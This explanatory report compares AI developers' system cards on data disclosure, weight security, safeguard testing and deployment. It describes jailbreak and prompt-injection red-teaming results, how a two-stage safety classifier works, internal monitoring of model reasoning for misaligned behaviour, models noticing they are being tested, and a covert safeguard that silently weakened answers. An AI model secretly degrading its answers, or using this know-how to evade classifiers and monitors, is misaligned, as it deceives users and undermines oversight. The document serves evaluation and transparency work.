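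| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Architecture | Detailed description | Not given | Not given |
| Type of data | Text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge | Public web data, public and private datasets, data generated by other models | "Diverse datasets" |
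| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | Not given | Not given |
| Filtering | Removes harmful content, especially on dangerous biology | Removes duplicates and classifies data | Reduces personal information |
| End date of data | June 2024 | Not given | Not given |
| Computing power | 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model | Not given | Not given |
| Access to weights | Download under the Apache 2.0 licence | Private | Private |

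Each gpt-oss model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. Both models are mixtures of experts, meaning that many of their layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the four with the highest scores, out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller one. All the experts have to be in memory, so the total count determines how much memory the model needs. The active count largely determines how much calculation each token takes. The larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one but uses only 1.4 times as many per token, so someone who knew only the totals would greatly overestimate the difference in running costs.

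Most of these details would have become public anyway, because people need to know how the layers and experts fit together to run the downloaded weights. OpenAI also reports a figure that nobody could work out from the files: training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly what 1,000 chips would do in three months. But it doesn't name the sources of the training data, which are the hardest information for a downloader to recover from the weights.

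Anthropic describes its training data in less than a page of a system card more than 300 pages long. The most specific part is about its web crawler, ClaudeBot. Website owners can identify the crawler and signal that it shouldn't crawl their sites, and Anthropic states that the crawler doesn't access pages that require a password or login. Anthropic also reports hiring people through outside platforms to compare answers and test the model's safety. It doesn't name the private datasets or the models that generated the synthetic data.

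In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence and then explains in general terms how it trains models to reason before answering. Elsewhere, it attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in the mix of data used in the first stage of training. The section on data doesn't describe that mix, so it doesn't help readers judge that claim.

### Which weights did the developer test?

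A test score applies only to the set of weights tested, and a developer makes many sets while training a model. ARC, for example, tested snapshots of GPT-4 earlier than the one OpenAI released. Anthropic addresses this by stating that every result in its June 2026 card comes from a final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

Comparisons with older models raise a similar problem. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from updated versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Suppose an older model scored 80 at launch, an updated version scores 85 and the new model scores 88. The new model is 8 points better than the original release but only 3 points better than the version it replaces. Using the current version is reasonable, but readers who combine scores from several cards could mistake an update to the old model for progress in the new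 one. A dated version number beside each score would prevent this.

Conversely, two product names can share one set of weights, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 when it wanted to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5 when it wanted to measure what the public would experience. It labels each result with the product tested, but two days after publication it corrected graphs for three sets of capability tests that had named Mythos instead of Fable. The mistake matters because Fable's classifiers can lower its score.

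Outside researchers can use downloadable weights to check a result on exactly the same model years later, but with a served model they depend on the developer to keep that version available. Even downloaded weights can differ from the tested ones, because people often compress them by storing each number less precisely, a process called quantization. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. The larger model's file is about 65 gigabytes, compared with about 234 at 16 bits per weight, and fits on a single high-end chip. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the weights already in this form, so its scores should apply to the files that people download, but they may not apply to copies that someone else has compressed further.

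### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or access rules, so those protections depend partly on keeping the weights secure. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that it encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved snapshots) and has tightened access to them. It also says that when internal work didn't comply with its new safeguards, it paused the work until the teams had fixed the problem. The card's section on internal deployment lists these measures but doesn't describe any attempt to defeat them.

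*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights, which was an improvement. Most of the US companies had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights, but an earlier review found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the commitments had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. Companies disclosed some of the new information in response to requests made for the index.

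Wan and colleagues think the level of detail they require about security carries little or no risk of helping thieves, though companies might worry that it does. They point out that Anthropic and Google both provide this detail, even though each withholds many other facts. A company earns the point by naming its security measures, so earning it doesn't show that the weights are safe. Protecting the weight files also doesn't stop distillation, which requires only a served model's answers.

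### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presented the first edition. In it, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, cited OpenAI's declared secrecy as an example of the industry becoming less transparent.

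The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on their main model as of May 2025. Seven did so, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

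The average final score was 41 out of 100. The table gives the percentage of indicators met on seven topics, for all 13 companies and for four of them.

| Topic | Average | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | DeepSeek (R1) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties, such as amount and languages | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Computing power, including energy use | 26% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
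| Data acquisition | 31% | 25% | 8% | 17% | 100% |
| Model information, such as size and architecture | 38% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Protections trained into the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Release | 69% | 75% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

On average, companies disclosed about as little about risks as about how they acquired their data. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose system cards contain long sections on risk, are much more open about risks and protections than about training. DeepSeek, which lets people download its weights, scored high on model information but low on risks and protections. IBM's perfect scores raise the averages considerably. Without IBM, the average for data properties would be about 8%.

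Companies scored well on release partly because they have their own reasons to publish that information. All 13 disclosed their terms of use, which help protect them in court, and a log of changes, which customers need. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, met none of the indicators for model information. Wan and colleagues concluded that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential facts about the model.

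The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high on average as those that don't, in part because they can disclose facts that weren't public.

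But the decline is only partly due to method, because some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed a year earlier. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025, neither company gave this information for its new model. Seven of the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both years did worse the second time. Of the six scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025.

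The exceptions were IBM, which rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells models to businesses and rose from 56 to 72. Both disclosed how much computing power they had used and what their models had cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's. Their disclosures show that a company can publish such figures and stay in business, but they are weaker evidence about the largest developers, which spend far more on training and may have more to lose by revealing how they did it.

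### Competition and misuse

Anthropic told the index's researchers that it withheld proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that a figure for computing power, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also warned that someone who knew where its training data came from could plant harmful material there, an attack known as data poisoning.

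The commercial argument is plausible for architecture and computing power, which developers spend heavily to get right. It is less plausible for the training data's cutoff date, which customers need and rivals can hardly exploit. Publishing the architecture doesn't seem dangerous in itself, since OpenAI published it in full for gpt-oss after testing whether attackers could misuse the model. Data poisoning is a more serious concern, but it applies to detailed lists of sources, not to the total amount of data or the mix of languages.

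Wan and colleagues suggest another reason, which the companies don't give. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. Developers therefore have a strong incentive not to disclose their sources, though that is hardly a reason for the public to accept the omission.

### What outsiders can't check

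The best argument for more disclosure is that training data can inflate the test results in the cards. A model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 20 were in its training data and it remembers all 20 answers. It gets those 20 right and 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68%. Only someone with access to the training data can measure this overlap directly. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much overlap there was.

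OpenAI used to report more about test questions in its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left out the results. OpenAI deliberately included some of the training examples from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and said so in a note on GPT-4's score of 92%. For the professional exams, OpenAI also calculated a score that excluded questions GPT-4 had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two results. OpenAI disclosed all this without publishing the data, so a developer can report contamination and still keep its sources secret.

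Copyright and privacy are harder to address this way, because the people affected want to know about particular works or records. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that disclosure should let copyright holders and privacy advocates check whether developers have respected their interests. A phrase such as "private datasets" doesn't let anyone do that. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these may not be enough either. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator might learn which dataset a company used and when it collected the data, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr also argues that a list of contents leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped a dataset.

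The case for disclosing training data is weaker for bias, because researchers can test a deployed model's answers about different groups without seeing the data, much as Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face recognition programs. Information about the data would mainly help them decide where to look and explain what they find. For example, if a card gave the proportion of text in each language, users of a rare language could learn in advance that the model might work badly for them.

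Figures for computing power can also help explain why models are improving. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that if progress comes mostly from more computing power, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power grids will limit its pace. If it comes mostly from better methods, progress could be much faster. Outside estimates of the computing power used for a model can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers have no estimate for half of the models in the chart she discusses. Developers have not given figures for any of the leading models.

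Ritchie notes that companies already have to know these figures for regulators and could publish them within a day. A reader of her article objected that companies would count calculations differently. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has a method for reporting computing power, and Google told the index's researchers that it endorses the method. Google objects mainly to publishing the figure together with the model's size, architecture and data. Ritchie asks only for the computing figure, which would reveal much less by itself.

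## How do the cards report safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safeguards at length, though they disclose little about how they train their models. Their safety scores are easy to misread because each score depends on which safeguards were on during the test. The same model may answer a dangerous question under one set of safeguards, refuse it under another, and under a third write an answer that a classifier blocks before the user sees it.

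### Three configurations to test

A helpful-only model tries to answer every request because its developer removed the training to refuse or never added it. Testers use it to find out what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard. The safety-trained model alone can refuse requests but has no classifiers or monitoring around it. Testing it shows how well the safety training worked and how much protection would remain if every safeguard outside the weights failed. Customers use the model with all its protections in place, and only testing that configuration shows what they can get from it. OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch covered roughly the first two configurations.

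| Configuration | Question it answers | Example from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Example from the GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What could the model do if no safeguard worked? | Red teaming on biological weapons | Some tests of advanced biology |
| Trained model alone | How does the model behave without outside protection? | Harmful requests sent to Mythos 5 | Main safety and jailbreak tests |
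| Model with its protections | What can a user get from the product? | Attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Tests for users under 18 |

When a model refuses test questions, its score can understate what it knows. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra scored 48.4% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment excludes refused questions, as it does for another biology test in the card, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. The lower score alone would understate how much the weights could help someone who had trained the refusals away.

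Helpful-only models are also an imperfect measure of ability. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher score. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for much of its testing on biological weapons. It didn't compare this snapshot directly with the final model but expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities. Even the helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks.

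Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 where refusals weren't a problem. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might help people design new biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for that danger, but was concerned enough to give Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology.

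### One set of weights, two sets of results

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a difference between their results should come from the safeguards. But Anthropic measured only a few things on both products, and the rest on one or the other.

All the cybersecurity scores come from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. This is the right setup for judging what vetted users of Mythos 5 can do, and what the public could do if Fable 5's safeguards failed completely. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to turn known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

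Anthropic doesn't report such scores for Fable 5. It argues that they would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's classifiers flag this kind of work and pass it to the older model. One test supports this argument. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. But they flagged them after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 could do some of the work first. The purpose of the tasks was also undisguised, whereas a real attacker would try to hide it.

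The cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier. The second classifier is a language model, and it combines its own output with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and then on attacks invented by automated red teamers, emphasising long tasks because these matter most for large-scale abuse. The classifiers also block dual-use work, which could serve either attack or defence.

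In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request, while the API refuses it by default. The same question can therefore count as answered in a test through the app and refused in a test through the API.

Anthropic tested both products on harmful requests, covering 16 areas of its usage policy and seven languages. It also checked how often they refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

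| Product tested | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 through the API | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5 through the API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat service | 98.51% | 0.49% |

For harmful requests, the first two rows differ by less than the margin of error, so Fable 5's extra classifiers made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising since they cover only a few of the topics in the test. Anthropic's chat service roughly halved the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 handled badly, from 3.06% to 1.49%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The likely cause is the system prompt, which Anthropic adds in its chat service but left out of the API test. Anthropic also relied on the system prompt to correct most of a decline in how the model responded to people discussing suicide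 and self-harm. A company that builds a product on the API without a similar prompt can't assume it will get either improvement.

The table doesn't show how often the new classifiers interrupt legitimate work. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests, but it didn't estimate how many of the interrupted sessions were harmless. If the classifiers trigger in 4% of sessions, they could be interrupting legitimate work in 1% of sessions or in all 4%, which is a large difference for users.

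### How well did Fable 5's safeguards resist attack?

Anthropic and outside testers also tried to break the cybersecurity safeguards. A jailbreak may work for only one task, or it may be universal, unlocking most or all forbidden tasks at once. Anthropic worried more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker needs to find only one. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failure to complete one would be evidence of good safeguards rather than of a weak model.

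The testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two companies, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Members of the public could also compete for rewards in a bug bounty. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
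| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One approach that worked on a Firefox task, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
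| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic's automated attacker provides the most useful comparison because it attempted the same tasks on several models. It completed 73% of them on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. The models' weights also differ, so the classifiers may not account for the whole drop, but a drop this large is hard to explain without them.

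The bug bounty is weaker evidence than 100,000 attempts would suggest. Unlike real attackers, participants couldn't automate their attacks, because they had no API access, and they couldn't go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. Anthropic states these limits in the card, along with the differences between the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 safeguards.

AISI's result also shows that safeguard test results depend heavily on the tester. Another outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name tried harmful single questions with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. AISI developed its own jailbreak and got answers to single questions within hours. A test that uses only known jailbreaks mostly shows whether the developer has dealt with those jailbreaks. AISI was still working on its attack when Anthropic released the model, and warned that the time it spent testing doesn't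 indicate how Fable 5 compares with other models.

Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days of Fable 5's launch. A jailbreak also led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

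The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will do against new ones. Anthropic doesn't mention the bypass in the card's list of changes, which runs to 25 June. The card's robustness results describe the safeguards at launch, and the current product's safeguards could be stronger or weaker.

### Testing Astra without its outer protections

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card focuses on the trained model alone. Its main safety benchmark uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI runs it without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. It does the same with its jailbreak tests. OpenAI says classifiers make the finished product much harder to jailbreak, but doesn't report how much harder in that section.

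Testing this way can reveal a decline in the model's own behaviour that a strong classifier would hide. It also makes releases easier to compare, because developers can change classifiers at any time and so alter the scores for the whole product. However, the results apply to a configuration that ordinary users never encounter. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of normal use.

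Because attackers can keep trying, one of the jailbreak tests gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts, and Astra passes only if it resists all of them. A model with a high refusal rate can easily fail such a test. If it resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, it would have only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. In OpenAI's test, the attacker also learns from the model's answers, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

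OpenAI made some exceptions and tested Astra with certain protections on. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group, and repeated tests on self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Gray Swan, a security company, tested a version of Astra with safeguards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

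The most informative exception is OpenAI's test of agents that use email, web browsers and other office software. OpenAI ran the agents with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must get the user's approval before acting. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
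|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Results with and without the default policy show how much the weights and the instructions each contribute. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra, which already behaved better without it. Reporting only the results with the policy would have understated how much the model itself had improved, while reporting only those without it would have overstated Sol's danger to people who used it with the policy.

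### The newest cards

Anthropic used the two-configuration design again for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, this time with both products in the same table of benchmark results, as paddo (2026) explains in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This addition is useful because it measures how much performance ordinary users lose to the safeguards.

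In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again described the two products as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The new card also seems to have the same main parts as the June card. Mowshowitz's walk-through, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers sections on cybersecurity, safeguards and harmlessness, and agent safety, in the same order as the June card.

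It is less clear what OpenAI has done for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November 2026, the recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included a system card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, but no card for GPT-6.2, so the September card is still the best guide to how OpenAI tests this family of models.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a product. The model complies with 20% of them, or 200. A classifier then checks those 200 and misses 5%, or 10. So 1% of the harmful requests get a harmful answer, a much lower rate than either layer could achieve alone.

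The calculation works only if the 5% applies to the requests that got past the model. Those may also be the hardest for the classifier, since a disguise that works on the model may well work on the classifier. If the classifier misses 30% of them, 60 harmful answers get through, or 6% of all requests.

A classifier's overall miss rate could hide this. If the classifier in the second case misses only 1% of the 800 requests that the model refuses anyway, it misses 68 of the 1,000 requests in total, or 6.8%. A classifier that misses 5% of every kind of request looks only slightly better overall, but it lets through 10 harmful answers instead of 60.

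A fallback model adds another route to a harmful answer. In the first case, the classifier catches 190 requests that the main model would have answered. If the service passes them to an older model that complies with 10%, another 19 get a harmful answer, and the total rises from 10 to 29. The older model's answers may be less dangerous because it knows less, but they still count as failures. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

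To do this calculation for a real product, a reader would need the card to state:

- which harmful requests the testers used, whether they disguised them, and how many attempts they made at each
- how many of those requests the model complied with when it had no outside protection
- how many of the requests that fooled the model also got past the classifiers
- what happened to blocked requests, including how any fallback model answered them
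- how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked.

The cards usually omit how often the classifiers miss requests that fooled the model. Anthropic reports that its automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5 but gives no result for the same attacker on Mythos 5, so readers can't tell how many attacks the model refused and how many the classifiers stopped. In its jailbreak section, OpenAI gives Astra's results without classifiers but no matching results with them.

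A developer can avoid the calculation by sending the same requests to the model alone and then to the finished product. OpenAI did something similar in 2023 with its DALL·E 3 prompts about public figures. Developers have a reason to withhold the requests or the exact classifier rules, because such details could help attackers. They have less reason to withhold the overall share of attempts that succeed, since an attacker who learns that it is 1% or 6% still has to find out which attempts work.

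### A safeguard that users couldn't see

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 described a safeguard that users could not have recognised in the product. If someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology did notify users when they triggered. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the description was in a paragraph of the 319-page card. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

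Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some companies to ignore the ban. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that secrecy also lets a safeguard be very narrow and trigger rarely, presumably because people who don't know they have triggered it can't easily learn to avoid it. The commentary still concludes that Anthropic should not have used a hidden safeguard, because users can't work with a product if they have to suspect the company of quietly altering their results.

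Others objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected less to the visible filters, which he considered frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

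The secrecy also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. Neither a researcher testing it on AI development nor a customer relying on its answer could have known whether a poor answer came from the limits of the weights or from the safeguard. With a visible fallback, they at least know which model answered.

On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic backed down and revised the card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this whole category of restrictions.

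The card worked in one respect, because critics could challenge the safeguard only after Anthropic had disclosed it. But Anthropic gave this controversial decision very little prominence, and most customers would never have found the paragraph themselves. The revised card has a dated note about the change, but Anthropic replaced the original description in the safeguards section, so anyone who wants the original wording needs an old copy or a critic's quotation.

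### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mainly on how and where someone uses a model, so in most cases it makes no sense to ask whether a model by itself is safe. Their argument would limit what any test of a model alone can establish.

A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text need not contain anything harmful, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. Biology presents a similar problem, since most of the questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are ordinary biology questions. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation by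 summarising true stories that someone else then presents misleadingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners can examine attachments, and a company that monitors an account can look at hundreds of requests together. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also want outside parties to lead red teaming, since developers have little incentive to discover misuse they can't prevent. They still see some use in training models to refuse, and their argument applies less strongly to problems other than misuse, such as bias and accidents.

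The 2026 cards support much of this argument. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that a user can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Refusal rates for single requests can't measure that danger. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was good at noticing when a series of innocent-looking requests in one conversation added up to a harmful plan, but a model can't do this for requests it never sees together. Anthropic also blocks dual-use cybersecurity work in Fable 5 but offers it to vetted users of Mythos 5, which fits the argument because a model can't reliably distinguish a defender from an attacker.

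But protections outside the model no longer apply once someone downloads or steals the weights, and fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. The main remaining limit on misuse from the developer's side is then what the model itself can do. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that deciding which is best in each case takes careful judgement.

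Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defences such as email scanners still work when attackers use stolen or downloaded models. That is true of phishing, where good scanners already exist, but it is less reassuring for new biological weapons, where defences are less developed and a single failure could be catastrophic.

Anthropic writes that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't believe that states were making this a priority. To judge what a state could do with that access, readers need the results from the helpful-only model and the unprotected Mythos 5, not those from Fable 5.

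## What do the cards say about deployment and finished products?

A company choosing an assistant for its staff wants to know who may use the product and through which apps, which tools the model can use, what standing instructions it has, whether teenagers are treated differently, and how the developer monitors for abuse. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra include much of this information, though rarely in one place.

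| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Public release, with extra help in cybersecurity and biology for vetted users |
| Interfaces | Separate results for the API and the chat service | Differences in monitoring between ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and two APIs |
| Tools | Safety tests with coding, computer and browser tools | Safety tests with email, browsers and office software |
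| Standing instructions | Problems that the chat service's system prompt corrects | Effect of a policy on when to ask for approval |
| Age | Child safety tests | Rules and tests for users under 18 |
| Use inside the company | Examples of good and bad work | Security rules and simulated coding tasks |

### Who gets access

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic explains the restriction but describes the number of partners only as "small". Readers might want a figure, because each partner is another place where someone could misuse the model or steal a login.

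OpenAI offers everyone the same Astra under one product name, but approved security professionals can get more help from it through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack (one that shows a flaw can be exploited), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of more arbitrary requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even for approved users.

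So whether Astra will write an attack depends largely on the account, and a refusal rate means little unless you know the account's level of access. According to the card, organisations join by applying for their teams, while individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many people it has admitted.

### Users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or encourage dangerous challenges, and to be more careful about subjects such as eating disorders. Separately from the model's training, ChatGPT limits some sensitive content, suggests breaks during long sessions and offers parental controls. With these protections on, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories OpenAI tested. The largest gains were on eating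 disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

All of this depends on recognising which users are teenagers. The section on young users doesn't explain how OpenAI predicts age or how often the prediction is wrong. If the prediction missed one teenager in five, those teenagers would get the adult rules, and the test scores wouldn't reflect that.

### Use inside the developer's own company

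OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use by the company's own staff because of Astra's abilities in hacking and in working without supervision. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, which it describes in a separate technical report. An Astra model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, then go through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Whenever the model uses tools, a monitor checks for misaligned behaviour and can alert people who can stop the work.

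The card also includes some results from simulations of how a new model would handle OpenAI employees' coding tasks. OpenAI has the model's written reasoning checked for signs of misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card later, received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, or about one in 1,200. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. Less serious flags were far more common, at 14.8% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

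These are some of the most useful figures in the card, because the tasks come from real work rather than from attempts to make the model fail. But OpenAI warns that customers use its models differently than its staff do. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 4.8% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

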